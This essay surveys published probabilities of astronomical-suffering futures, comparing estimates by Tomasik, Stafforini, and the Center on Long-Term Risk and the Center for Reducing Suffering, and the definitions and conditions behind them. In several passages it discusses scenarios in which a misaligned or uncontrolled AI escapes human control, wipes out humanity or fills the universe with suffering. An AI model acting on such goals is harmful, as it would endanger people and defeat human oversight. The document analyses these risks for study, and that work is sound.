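# Published probabilities of astronomical suffering and the reasoning behind them

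## What the published figures are probabilities of

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. The idea comes from writing about the very long-term future, much of which starts from the possibility that humans, their descendants or their machines may one day fill a large part of the galaxy with minds. There would then be vastly more beings able to be happy or miserable, and even if only a small share of them were miserable, their suffering could exceed all the suffering in history. Since about 2011, a few researchers and writers have given explicit probabilities for futures of this kind. Their estimates differ widely, partly because they disagree about what will happen and partly because they are answering different questions.

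The scenarios rarely involve anyone who wants suffering for its own sake. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, a talk for the research group now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes three other ways suffering could arise. People might build the first sentient machines in very large numbers and hurt them without noticing, because the machines have no language to complain in. An AI with a goal unrelated to suffering might run simulations that contain sentient beings, or use worker programs that learn from something like pain. And rivals in a conflict might cause suffering that all of them dislike. In the first two cases, the suffering is a by-product of pursuing something else.

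The definition in the opening sentence follows Daniel's talk. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since replaced it with one about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where significance is relative to the expected future suffering that people could do something about. Lukas Gloor, who used to work there, explained the change in a 2022 comment on MichaelA's *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020). He wrote that under the old wording, a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants sometimes get headaches could count as an s-risk, and readers took the label to mean that somebody wanted to prevent the utopia. He also wanted to reserve the term for outcomes large enough to matter in practice.

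The new wording changes what forecasters are assigning probabilities to. It replaces a threshold fixed by past suffering with one that depends on how much suffering the forecaster expects, so for someone who already expects a great deal, only something worse qualifies. The headache utopia adds to the probability only under the old wording.

### Putting numbers on beliefs

Every published figure on this subject is a subjective probability, or credence, which is a number for how strongly a person believes something. There are no past cases to count, as an insurer can count house fires. A credence of 30% means, roughly, that the person would think 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Brian Tomasik, an early writer on the subject, publishes a table of his credences on his website, Reducing Suffering, and warns that most of them are "just quick intuitive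 guesses". He gives numbers anyway because they are a little more specific than words like "probable", and because one number can sum up many facts and hunches. That is a fair defence, but it also means that a reader usually cannot tell which hunches went into the number.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another happens. A climber's chance of injury if she sets out in a storm may be 50%, while her chance of a storm injury this year is 1%, because she almost never sets out in storms. Multiplication links the two:

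P(storm outing and injury) = P(storm outing) × P(injury, given a storm outing).

If an outing in a storm has a 2% chance of happening, and an outcome has a 50% chance of following from it, the probability of both is 2% × 50%, or 1%. Like the 50%, Tomasik's 72% is conditional, because it is his probability that space colonization will cause more suffering than it prevents "if it happens".

Some authors use a Fermi-style decomposition, which splits a question into smaller ones, puts a guess on each and combines the guesses. If the event requires every step in a chain, the author multiplies the guesses. Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and he acknowledged the method's weaknesses. People may treat the steps as less connected than they are, because it is hard to properly imagine that the earlier ones have come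 true. The answer also depends on the number of steps. In a hypothetical case, someone who is reluctant to go above 80% on any step, and so gives each one 80%, will reach 33% with five steps and 17% with eight, even though the final event is the same.

Other authors list separate routes to the same outcome, any one of which would be enough, so each added route raises the total probability. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance, the chance that none of them happens is 0.98^10, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance that at least one does. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, uses this form of argument to hold that the chance of some scenario with astronomical suffering may be fairly high even if each particular scenario is improbable. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the calculation assumes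 that the routes are independent. If all ten require machines that can feel, and machines cannot feel, then none of them can happen, so the total may be well below 18%.

### Four different events

The published figures concern at least four events:

- (a) Space colonization causes added suffering, meaning more suffering than it prevents, whatever happiness it also creates.
- (b) Astronomical suffering occurs, even if it occurs inside a mostly happy future.
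- (c) The future is net-negative: the bad in it outweighs the good, so that it is worse than an empty universe.
- (d) The future is near-worst, or about as bad as is physically possible.

Added suffering (a) is a low bar. Tomasik calls it "net suffering", a term that is easy to misread because happiness does not count toward it. In his example, an action that causes one unit of suffering and prevents four others prevents three units of net suffering. A colonized galaxy with trillions of happy inhabitants and a small amount of minor pain therefore meets the description, unless the colonists also prevent at least as much suffering as they cause. The colonists might do so. MichaelA mentions, as a more speculative possibility, that vast numbers of beings may be suffering elsewhere in the universe and that humans could one day help them.

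Astronomical suffering (b) depends on the absolute amount of suffering. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. Only about one being in ten billion is unhappy, and most outside observers would call such a civilization a triumph. The event is still an s-risk because it has so many victims. Althaus and Gloor add that it is not an existential risk, meaning a threat of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, though they allow that slightly more of that potential would have been realized if the unhappy beings had been happy too.

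People who agree on every fact about a future can still disagree about whether it is net-negative (c), because the answer also depends on a value judgment about how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering. Althaus and Gloor call this the normative exchange rate. If each unhappy being in their example is as badly off as each happy being is well off, then at an even exchange rate the good outweighs the bad by ten billion to one. But Tomasik leans intuitively towards the view that no amount of pleasure can outweigh extreme pain. By that standard, the same future is net-negative if the 10^25 unhappy beings are in extreme pain.

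Another kind of claim concerns the expected balance of happiness and suffering. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) privately estimate the ratio of future happiness to suffering at 1,000,000 to 1. They think this is far too high, though they also expect more happiness than suffering if the two are weighted equally. They add that the median future is less likely to be positive, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few improbable futures that contain vast amounts of it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the future is slightly net-negative and a 10% chance that it is magnificent. The future is then very good on average, even though the probability of (c) is 90%.

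A near-worst future (d) requires almost all resources to go into suffering. The by-product routes do not easily lead there, because a civilization pursuing another goal spends most of its resources on that goal. Daniel considers the objection that a universe full of suffering is too specific an outcome to arise unless someone aims at it. He agrees that an AI with suffering as its final goal is very unlikely, and argues that accident and conflict could produce the suffering instead. That is a good answer for astronomical suffering (b), which needs only a small fraction of a galaxy, but it does much less to make a near-worst future likely.

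### One set of beliefs and four answers

In this example, one person divides the whole future into six possibilities and counts one unit of happiness as offsetting one unit of suffering. All the numbers are invented.

| Future (invented example) | Probability | (a) Added suffering | (b) Astronomical suffering | (c) Net-negative | (d) Near-worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expansion beyond Earth | 40% | does not arise | no | no | no |
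| Expansion that reduces suffering | 10% | no | no | no | no |
| Expansion that adds a modest amount of suffering | 10% | yes | no | no | no |
| Mostly happy civilization with an astronomically large suffering minority | 30% | yes | yes | no | no |
| Net-negative but not near-worst | 9% | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Near-worst | 1% | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Expansion happens in the last five rows, which add up to 60%. It adds suffering in the last four, which add up to 50%. The probability of added suffering given expansion is therefore 50 ÷ 60, or about 83%. Astronomical suffering occurs in the last three, which add up to 40%. A net-negative future has a probability of 10%, and a near-worst future has a probability of 1%.

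So the same person can truthfully publish 83%, 40%, 10% or 1% without changing their mind. A reader who saw the 83% and the 1% in separate essays would probably think one author was a pessimist and the other an optimist.

Changing the condition can also change the probabilities. Dropping the assumption of expansion lowers the probability of added suffering from 83% to 50%, and adding it raises the probability of astronomical suffering from 40% to 67%. So can a change in the person's values. If the person comes to believe that no happiness can make up for extreme suffering, and the minority in the fourth row suffers extremely, that row becomes net-negative and (c) rises from 10% to at least 40%, even though the person still expects the same things to happen.

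The figures also cover different time spans. Carlsmith's question ends in 2070, while Tomasik's figure for colonization has no end date. Because filling a galaxy takes a very long time, someone who gives astronomical suffering a 40% probability over the whole future might reasonably give it less than 1% by 2100.

Two published figures can be compared only if they refer to the same event, condition and time span. When an author leaves one of these out, a reader can sometimes still infer a bound. A near-worst future is also net-negative and contains astronomical suffering, so its probability cannot exceed that of either over the same period and under the same condition. Few other conversions are safe. For example, a net-negative future need not contain astronomical suffering, because a civilization that never left Earth could be worse than nothing but too small to contain suffering on that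 scale.

### Extinction and p(doom)

Extinction estimates and "p(doom)" figures are not s-risk probabilities. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI brings about a catastrophe for humanity. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, uses the term for an existential catastrophe caused by AI and cites two computer scientists at the extremes, Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero. A p(doom) figure does not necessarily indicate how much suffering the person giving it expects.

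Existential catastrophe itself covers several outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent loss of human influence over the future, and notes that humans could lose that influence and still live in material prosperity. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) splits p(doom) into four component probabilities and shows that the same total can correspond to quite different outcomes for growth and welfare. Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates of the components, and without a breakdown nobody can tell how much of a p(doom) figure comes from outcomes that involve great suffering.

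Extinction and astronomical suffering can come together or apart. An encyclopedia entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, in *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, gives a case for each combination. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers would ideally want, might:

- wipe out humanity and cause no further suffering;
- wipe out humanity and then simulate many suffering alien civilizations;
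- keep humans as something like pets, with their growth limited but without immense suffering;
- fill the universe with severe suffering without human extinction.

All four would count towards p(doom), and only the second and the last are s-risks.

If s-risks were a subclass of existential risks, an estimate of existential catastrophe from all causes would be a ceiling on their probability, but writers disagree about whether s-risks are a subclass. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls them a special class of existential risk. Daniel also introduced them as a subclass in his talk, though the published version has a later note that there may be exceptions, such as a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, which some people would regard as humanity's potential fulfilled. MichaelA lists the subclass view among common mistakes, while granting that on a sufficiently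 suffering-focused ethics almost any future that still contained suffering might count as an existential catastrophe. On most other views, Althaus and Gloor's future with 10^25 unhappy beings is a counterexample, since nobody with ordinary values would call it doom. Estimates of p(doom) also cover only catastrophes that AI causes, whereas settlers could spread wild-animal suffering to other planets without AI.

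The invented table has no row for extinction, so a person could hold every belief in it and put human extinction at either 5% or 60%. If humans die out and nothing replaces them, the result belongs in the first row. If an AI kills everyone and then expands, the result could belong in any of the other five rows, depending on what the AI builds and whether what it builds can feel.

Daniel links the two kinds of estimate by arguing that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction from AI, since both rest on much the same technology. He adds that anyone who worries about extinction but not s-risks should explain why. But he doesn't say how much less likely s-risks are, and a person with a p(doom) of 20% would also need to judge what the survivors or successors would do, and which of their creations could suffer, to reach a probability of astronomical suffering.

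## Suffering-focused researchers and their figures

Suffering-focused writers, who prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness, did much of the early work on s-risks. Most of their explicit probabilities come from Brian Tomasik. Researchers at two small organizations, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering, generally argue that the probability is too high to ignore but don't give a figure.

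In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) puts the probability that space colonization by humans or post-humans (descendants greatly changed by technology) would cause more suffering than it reduces at about 70%, and the probability of the reverse at about 30%. The table of beliefs on his website gives 72% for nearly the same claim, but most of the numbers there are quick guesses, so the two-point difference means little. The 70% and 72% figures are about whether colonization would increase suffering, and Tomasik says in a footnote that it would plausibly increase happiness too.

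His 72% probability that colonizing space would add suffering is confident by the standards of his table. He puts most of the other claims about what raises or lowers suffering in the far future between 47% and 58%. For example, he gives 50% to the claim that faster technological innovation increases it and 52% to the claim that electing more liberal politicians reduces it. He explains that long-run effects are extremely difficult to predict, and that even if the effective-altruism movement cared only about suffering, he might not go above 60–65% on whether it would reduce suffering overall.

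Tomasik's 70% figure also leaves out bargaining. He expects someone to keep developing the technology whatever its critics do, and he advises people who want to reduce suffering to make a deal in which they don't oppose space colonization and its supporters take stronger precautions against suffering. If such deals worked, colonization would do less harm than he assumes in his estimate.

### Tomasik's four routes

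For each way colonization might reduce suffering, Tomasik asks whether a matching mechanism would increase it at least as much. He does this for wild animals, simulations, the inner workings of AI systems, and causes nobody has thought of yet.

Space colonists could take wild animals with them. Most wild animals die painful deaths soon after birth, so Tomasik thinks an Earth-like ecosystem on another planet would be full of suffering. Some people nevertheless want to create many such ecosystems, by terraforming (making a planet habitable) or by directed panspermia (sending living organisms to planets that could support them). Space travel might also reduce suffering through what the philosopher David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions", in which probes would relieve the suffering of animals that already live elsewhere.

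Tomasik thinks humans are less likely to rescue alien life from suffering than to spread life to other planets. Nobody has found any alien life to rescue, and most of what exists may be something like bacteria or plants. Environmentalists might want to leave alien habitats alone, and other people might not pay for rescue missions unless the missions also mined the planets. Spreading life seems more likely to him because people already know that Earth's animals can feel, more planets can probably support life than have it now, and small capsules of life are easier to send than probes that can find and relieve suffering. He concedes that humans might not be very keen to spread life. He also concedes that terraforming may be irrelevant, because it would take at least thousands of years and he expects human-level digital intelligence, which doesn't need habitable planets, within a few hundred.

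In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni similarly says that future civilizations may have only weak reasons to create biological life. But he notes that people who value untouched nature for its own sake would not accept digital minds as a substitute.

Tomasik's argument about energy matters more to his conclusion, because it applies even if the rescue missions go ahead. He would still expect colonization to add suffering if every reachable planet were full of suffering animals and the colonists were determined to help them. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and colonists who captured more could run far more intelligent computation than biology does.

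To use invented numbers, if the colonists ran a million times as much computation as the animals' brains did, and each unit of it contained a thousandth as much suffering, total suffering would rise about a thousandfold even if they saved every animal. The argument fails only if the density of suffering in the computations is, in Tomasik's words, "exceedingly low". He gives no estimate of that density, which would be zero if computers cannot feel.

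Some of the computation might go into simulations. Scientists might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to learn what sorts of aliens exist, and the simulated animals might suffer as real ones do. AIs at war might simulate vast numbers of possible battles, roughly as a chess program plays out possible games, and might have to model the fighters in so much detail that the fighters could have feelings.

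Aliens might already run simulations like these, and humans might persuade them to be more humane. Tomasik takes this hopeful possibility seriously because he suspects that humans are more empathetic than the average civilization. One reason is that parental instincts and trade have made humans unusually empathetic among Earth's animals. Another is that people tend to agree with the morals they grew up with, though this reason is weaker because an alien could say the same about its own civilization. But he points out that post-humans might run their own simulations of nature for its beauty, animals for experiments or pets for company. They would also tend to simulate minds similar to their own, which are more likely to be sentient than those a random alien civilization would simulate.

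Suffering could also arise inside the programs that do an AI's work. An advanced AI might run programs that learn from something like reward and punishment on a massive scale because they are useful. These programs might resemble the pain processes in a human brain closely enough that Tomasik would say they suffer. He calls them "suffering subroutines" and thinks any advanced AI might end up using them, whoever built it. The only way he suggests to reduce this suffering is that humans might ask aliens to design their subroutines more humanely, which he admits is speculative.

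The s-risk from digital workers depends heavily on how hard it is to build useful ones that suffer little or not at all, and DiGiovanni says nobody knows how hard that is. He thinks an s-risk from this cause is unlikely by default if it is very easy, but if it is hard, some of the people or AIs in charge may not have enough reason to make the effort.

Tomasik thinks it plausible that something totally unexpected will cause most future suffering. An optimist could treat this uncertainty as a reason to keep humanity's options open, because wiser descendants could stop expanding if they found it was a mistake, or use new discoveries to reduce suffering. Tomasik replies that they may not do the right thing. If they discovered an enormous new source of computing power, he expects most of them would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. He expects new powers to add suffering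 more often than they remove it, because people who want to create more life usually outnumber those who want less.

Tomasik does allow that some discoveries would mostly help. People might learn that certain routine physical processes amount to suffering, and almost everyone would agree to redesign them if that could be done easily. He gives a "maybe ~10%" chance that, after enough reflection, he would adopt a view of suffering broad enough to include large parts of the physical world.

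A civilization that thought carefully about its values might also come to care more about suffering. But he doubts that power usually works this way. In his table, he assigns a probability of only 0.5% to an AI design very close to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. That figure assumes that humans build human-level AI, and it excludes other ways of teaching an AI human values.

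Most of these arguments assume that computers can suffer, so Tomasik's 70% seems to depend heavily on that assumption. If machines cannot feel, the arguments from simulations, subroutines and energy all fail. Little would remain except the balance between spreading animals and rescuing them, which Tomasik himself thinks may never matter much. His list also starts with ways of adding suffering and then looks for their opposites. Someone who started with ways technology has relieved suffering, such as anaesthesia, might produce a different list and a lower figure.

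### The other figures in Tomasik's table

Tomasik's table gives 50% to the claim that Earth-originating intelligence will colonize the entire galaxy. A reader might want to combine this with the 72%:

0.50 × 0.72 = 0.36, or 36%.

Multiplying Tomasik's 50% by his 72% gives 36%, but he does not make that claim himself. The two figures also cover different scenarios. The 50% is the probability that any intelligence from Earth, including an AI that has escaped human control, colonizes the whole galaxy. The 72% is the probability that "human-inspired" colonization of any size adds suffering. Multiplying them assumes that the 72% also holds for runaway AIs, and it leaves out civilizations that settle a few thousand stars and stop. Even then, 36% would be a probability of added suffering, which need not be astronomical.

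He is nearly undecided about whether human control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can do, would reduce suffering. In his table, he gives 52% to the claim that human-controlled AGI would "in expectation" result in less suffering than uncontrolled AGI. This is a claim about averages, so a small chance of something extremely bad could outweigh what happens in most cases.

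Tomasik explains part of his doubt with the standard example of an uncontrolled AI, a paperclip maximizer, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He thinks a generally intelligent one could cause new suffering as it spread, even if it also ended the suffering of wild alien animals by wiping them out. It would have reason to do science, possibly including experiments on sentient creatures, and its factories would need large numbers of robots and programs, some of which might suffer.

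An uncontrolled AI might cause much more suffering than one with human values because it would be less humane. But some uncontrolled AIs might cause less, especially those whose goal is to minimize something, such as cancer or death. Human control also carries risks because humans are particularly inclined to create minds like their own. DiGiovanni adds that a failed attempt to make an AI care about suffering could lead it to try to increase it.

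Tomasik also doesn't assume that humans will stay in control. He argues that human values would probably shape the future only if a singleton, meaning a single agent or government that controls everything that matters, took charge of Earth's development. Without one, competition might favour whichever agents expanded most efficiently, whatever they valued. The singleton would also have to keep its goals stable while it redesigned itself, and its designers would have to care about more than their own gain. His table gives a 72% probability for a singleton of some sort but no figures for the other two conditions.

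### The comparison with alien colonizers

Tomasik is unsure whether human colonization of space would add suffering. One of his main reasons is that if humans didn't colonize, aliens might later colonize the same part of the universe and do more harm. He works through this possibility with numbers he chose for the sake of argument.

He assigns −0.5 to colonization by humans with human values, −1 to colonization by aliens, and 0 to no colonization, with more negative numbers meaning more suffering. P is the probability that aliens will colonize if Earth does not. If humans are certain to keep control, colonizing is worth −0.5 and staying home is worth −P, so colonizing is better when P is above 0.5.

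But humans may not keep control. Let Q be the probability that evolutionary competition or a rogue AI takes over Earth's colonization, and suppose that the result would be as bad as colonization by aliens. The value of Earth's colonization is then:

(−1 × Q) + (−0.5 × (1 − Q)).

With Q = 0.5, this is −0.5 − 0.25, or −0.75. Earth's colonization is better only if −0.75 > −P, so P now has to be above 0.75.

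Tomasik suspects that a Q of 0.5 is too low, given how often one dominant power has replaced another in Earth's history. A higher Q makes colonizing harder to justify. By the same formula, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.5Q, so if Q is 0.8, colonizing is justified only if aliens are more than 90% likely to come.

He finds it hard to defend a P above 75% because nobody knows why humans have seen no sign of aliens, although he mentions an argument that P could be quite high. His own value seems to be lower, since his table gives 67% to the "Rare Earth" explanation, on which planets with complex life are very uncommon. If that explanation is right, there may be no aliens close enough to take humanity's place.

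So far, a rogue AI has been exactly as harmful as an alien civilization. Tomasik next lets H stand for the value of colonization by a rogue AI, and assumes that aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to one. The two options become:

- Earth colonizes: (H × Q) − 0.5 × (1 − Q)
- Earth does not colonize: P × [(H × Q) − 1 × (1 − Q)]

With Q = 0.5, Earth's colonization is better if 0.5H − 0.25 > P × (0.5H − 0.5). Doubling both sides gives H − 0.5 > P × (H − 1). Because H is zero or negative, H − 1 is negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality:

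P > (H − 0.5)/(H − 1).

| Value of colonization by a rogue AI (H) | Value if Earth colonizes | Value if aliens certainly colonize instead | P must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −0.75 | −1.0 | 0.75 |
| −2 | −1.25 | −1.5 | 0.83 |

When H is −1, the threshold is still 0.75. The worse a rogue AI would be, the surer one has to be that aliens would come, because colonizing always carries the risk of a rogue AI, while staying home carries it only if aliens come. Human compassion helps only if humans stay in control, and its advantage over the aliens doesn't grow with the harm from a rogue AI. Even if a rogue AI would cause no suffering, P still has to be above 0.5.

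Tomasik acknowledges that other input values could favour colonization. He also doubts the assumption that humans would do less harm than aliens, because human-inspired computations would be closer to the kinds of minds whose suffering humans recognize and so might contain more suffering by human standards. Since he gives both kinds of colonization negative values from the start, the calculation cannot be evidence for his 70% estimate. It only shows how likely aliens would have to be for this objection to succeed.

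The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* (2021) considers s-risks from alien civilizations, which discussions of s-risks often leave out, and concludes that humans might prevent a great deal of suffering as well as cause it. Tomasik's figure is below 100% for the same reason, though he gives less weight to the possibility that humans will prevent suffering than to the possibility that they will cause it.

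### The Center on Long-Term Risk

Other suffering-focused researchers are more reluctant to give numbers. In their Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor call the probability of astronomical suffering "difficult to assess" but "significant", without giving a percentage. They argue that many separate routes lead to such suffering. They also suggest that people underestimate its probability because they avoid thinking about horrors and tend to overestimate the chance of good events and underestimate the chance of bad ones. Evolution offers a precedent of sorts, since it is as indifferent to suffering as a misaligned AI might be and has produced vast numbers of suffering wild animals.

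Althaus and Gloor also argue that allowing for unknown causes and faulty models should bring the expected amounts of happiness and suffering closer together. Someone who expects a million times as much happiness as suffering needs enormous amounts of evidence.

These are reasons to raise an estimate, but they don't provide a starting estimate or determine how much to raise it. An optimist who starts at 0.1% and corrects for wishful thinking might end up at 0.2% or 5%.

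Althaus and Gloor also consider the objection that if an indifferent AI could create suffering by accident, it could create happiness by accident too. They reply that human values are complex, so far fewer arrangements of matter would contain something that people value highly than would contain strong suffering. But this comparison holds happiness to a higher standard than suffering. They suggest that many people would not care much about a few seconds of intense happiness in a mind with no past or future, but someone who thinks that pleasure is good wherever it occurs would count it. The objection also matters only for whether the future is net-negative, because accidental happiness would not make astronomical suffering less likely.

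In a talk for the same organization, Daniel came closer to an estimate, claiming that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction from AI. He expects many listeners to find suffering on a cosmic scale absurd when humans have not even reached Mars, as he says he did at first, and he asks them to distrust that reaction. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and they cannot recall something that has never happened. He is probably right that this makes s-risks feel less likely than they are, but a galaxy-wide utopia has never happened either, so the same bias could make people underestimate the chance of that too.

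Daniel also denies that he is making a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that hell would be so bad that even a tiny chance of it should decide how a person lives. His worry depends on artificial sentience and superintelligent AI. He says that most philosophers' theories of the mind today leave room for machines that can feel, and that there were already other reasons to expect superintelligent AI. He concludes only that reasoning of this kind "could in principle" show that the risk is not negligibly small, and he says that s-risks "may be unlikely".

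Daniel compares the probability of s-risks with that of extinction, so the number a listener takes from the claim depends on their own estimate of extinction risk. Someone who puts extinction from AI at 1% would put s-risks at a little under 1%, and someone who puts it at 50% would put them at a little under 50%.

DiGiovanni writes that the worst s-risks seem "much less likely" than risks such as human extinction. This is compatible with Daniel's statement, which is about s-risks in general and extinction from AI, while DiGiovanni's is about the worst s-risks and extinction from any cause. For example, a person could agree with both and give 12% to extinction from any cause, 10% to extinction from AI, 8% to s-risks in general and 0.1% to the worst s-risks.

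DiGiovanni sets out the case for a low probability more fully than Daniel does. That case rests on the lack of direct empirical evidence of s-risks and on the reasons most intelligent agents have to shape the future towards goals other than suffering. His main answer is that technology could both make space settlement possible and let powerful agents cause enormous suffering without wanting it. His example is factory farming. Producers killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020, over a period in which human lives plausibly improved. This is good evidence that progress for humans can come with growing harm to others, though applying it to space settlement is a large extrapolation.

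DiGiovanni also notes that the probability of s-risks may be very sensitive to factors about which people alive today will remain largely uncertain, which would make it hard to give an exact figure. He presents this as an objection to the idea that present-day work can reduce s-risks, and answers that it may still be possible to influence conditions that would last for a very long time once in place. That answer might justify trying to avoid a bad state of the world without knowing exactly how likely it is.

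### The Center for Reducing Suffering

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* refuses most directly to give a number, stating that "we cannot calculate the precise probability of an s-risk". Its argument starts from a puzzle in which a stranger promises an infinite reward tomorrow in return for $100 today. A simple calculation of expected gain favors paying, however unlikely the stranger is to be honest. One way to avoid this conclusion is to treat extremely small probabilities as zero. The Center accepts that this may be sensible, but argues that the probability of s-risks is above the cut-off.

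But it doesn't give a cut-off for "non-negligible". It mentions one in a million, one in a billion and one in a trillion, and calls any choice somewhat arbitrary. Probabilities of one in a thousand and 50% would both be well above all three, so the term is compatible with almost every position in the debate except the view that s-risks are practically impossible.

The Center for Reducing Suffering gives four reasons for its claim. S-risks could come about in many ways, and some of them, such as industrial animal farming and authoritarian rule, do not require digital minds. S-risks could arise from cruelty, indifference or nature, which have all caused mass suffering before. Technology creates new ways to cause harm, including some that nobody can foresee yet. The future population could be so large that a disaster affecting a tiny fraction of it would still cause astronomical suffering.

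The point about population is strongest under a definition based on past suffering, such as the Center's. Under the Center on Long-Term Risk's newer definition, a bigger population can also raise the threshold.

Tobias Baumann, who co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, takes much the same position. In *S-risk FAQ* (2017), he argues that dismissing s-risks requires high confidence that their probability is negligible, and that such confidence is hard to justify given the many possible routes to astronomical suffering, the plausibility of the underlying assumptions, and the precedent of factory farming. Rozas (2023), in a journal review of Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), says the book starts from a similar claim, that the risks are "not negligible". The book's announcement, *New book on s-risks*, says the book concentrates on s-risks that are "both realistic and avoidable".

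Baumann thinks one would have to be unusually optimistic to rule out s-risks. He takes seriously the argument that humans care at least a little about suffering and that technology will make it easier to avoid. But he replies that people tend to choose the most economically efficient solution even when it causes suffering, as they did with factory farming, and that the argument does not cover suffering from conflict or malice. Even if the proportion of suffering in the future falls, the total could rise with the population, though Baumann does not claim to know whether it will.

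He does not need a more exact figure because, in his view, a non-negligible probability is enough to justify concern, even for someone who thinks a utopia is quite possible. The choice of what to work on depends on two ratios, which he takes from David Althaus. The expected suffering-to-happiness ratio (ESR) is how much suffering a person expects in the future relative to happiness. The normative suffering-to-happiness ratio (NSR) is how much weight the person gives to suffering relative to happiness. The higher the product of the two, the stronger the case for working on s-risks instead of extinction.

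For example, suppose two people both expect one unit of suffering for every 50 units of happiness, so their ESR is 0.02. One of them gives suffering and happiness equal weight, so his NSR is 1 and the product is 0.02. The other thinks one unit of suffering is as bad as 100 units of happiness are good, so her NSR is 100 and the product is 2. On her values, the expected suffering outweighs the expected happiness, although the two agree about every probability. A better estimate of the probability might therefore not change what either of them does. Probabilities are still necessary, because estimating an ESR requires at least a rough idea of how likely the bad futures are and how much suffering they would contain.

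In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, Magnus Vinding, the Center's other co-founder, calls it "perhaps more than 10 percent likely" that technology will reach its physical limits in areas such as computing power and materials. Such futures matter for s-risks because he expects the largest populations of sentient beings to live in them. But the figure is not an s-risk estimate. Vinding thinks that advanced civilizations could have nearly the same technology and very different values and institutions, so the 10% does not indicate how much of the technology would be controlled by people or machines that cause suffering.

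In *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes*, Vinding uses historical examples to question the belief that humanity is steadily becoming wiser and more moral. He is more skeptical than Tomasik that suffering is widespread, and in a separate essay he argues against the idea that it might exist in bacteria or the simplest physical processes. That idea is close to the broad view that Tomasik gives himself a 10% chance of adopting. Vinding points out that some people have genetic conditions that seem to prevent them from feeling any pain or suffering, even though their brains contain countless particles, cells and electrical signals. If those were enough to produce suffering, he argues, these people should suffer too. He considers this a strong reason to doubt the idea, but not a disproof.

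## Writers who think net-negative futures unlikely

In *My beliefs* (2015), Tomasik's friend Pablo Stafforini filled in a copy of Tomasik's table with his own credences. He deleted Tomasik's answers and reordered the rows before starting, and did not change his numbers after comparing the two sets. They agreed more than he had expected, but seemed far apart on the claim that "human-inspired colonization of space will cause net suffering if it happens". Tomasik currently gives it 72%. Stafforini gave it 1% in 2015 and 10% in *My beliefs, updated*, which lists his views as of November 2020.

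### One sentence with two meanings

The gap comes mostly from different readings of the phrase "net suffering". Tomasik means that colonization causes more suffering than it prevents. Stafforini took the phrase to mean that suffering would outweigh happiness, and Tomasik's answer puzzled him. Stafforini then wondered whether Tomasik meant only that there would be more suffering after colonization than before. He called that "virtually certain" and gave it a probability of 99%.

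| Claim about a colonized future | Tomasik | Stafforini |
|---|---|---|
| Colonization adds suffering | 72% | 99% |
| Suffering outweighs happiness | no figure in his table | 10% |

The 62 points between 72% and 10% are therefore no measure of how far the two men disagree. On the question that both have answered, Stafforini is the more pessimistic, by 27 points. (His 99% dates from 2015, but he says his comments from that year still largely reflect his thinking.)

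Differences in wording may also explain some of the 27-point gap. If humans settle a region that crueler aliens would otherwise have settled later, Stafforini's version of the claim is true because the region contains more suffering than before, but Tomasik's may be false because it contains less than it would have without humans.

Stafforini and Tomasik disagree about how to weigh suffering. Stafforini thinks that suffering of a given intensity is exactly as bad as happiness of that intensity is good, and he gives a 1% probability to an ethics that focuses on extreme suffering. Tomasik thinks there is no natural way to match the two intensities. They could therefore expect the same future and still disagree about whether it was worth having.

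Stafforini gives 10% because he expects agents who strongly prefer happiness to suffering to shape the future and to have driven most other sentient life extinct. Those extinctions would remove most wild animals, which might otherwise suffer in huge numbers whatever the agents preferred. But in his comment he doesn't mention the digital workers and simulated creatures that worry Tomasik. If these greatly outnumbered the agents in charge, the agents' preference for happiness would make a net-negative future unlikely only if they cared about happiness in other minds as well as their own.

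The 10% is also conditional on colonization. Stafforini puts the chance of Earth-originating intelligence colonizing the entire galaxy at 15%, partly because he thinks extinction might well come first. Multiplying the 15% by the 10% would be a mistake, as it would be with Tomasik's figures.

### Less suffering from an uncontrolled AI

Stafforini also gives a 5% probability to the claim that human-controlled AGI would result in less expected suffering than uncontrolled AGI, an answer that looks alarming out of context. Tomasik gives the same claim 52%.

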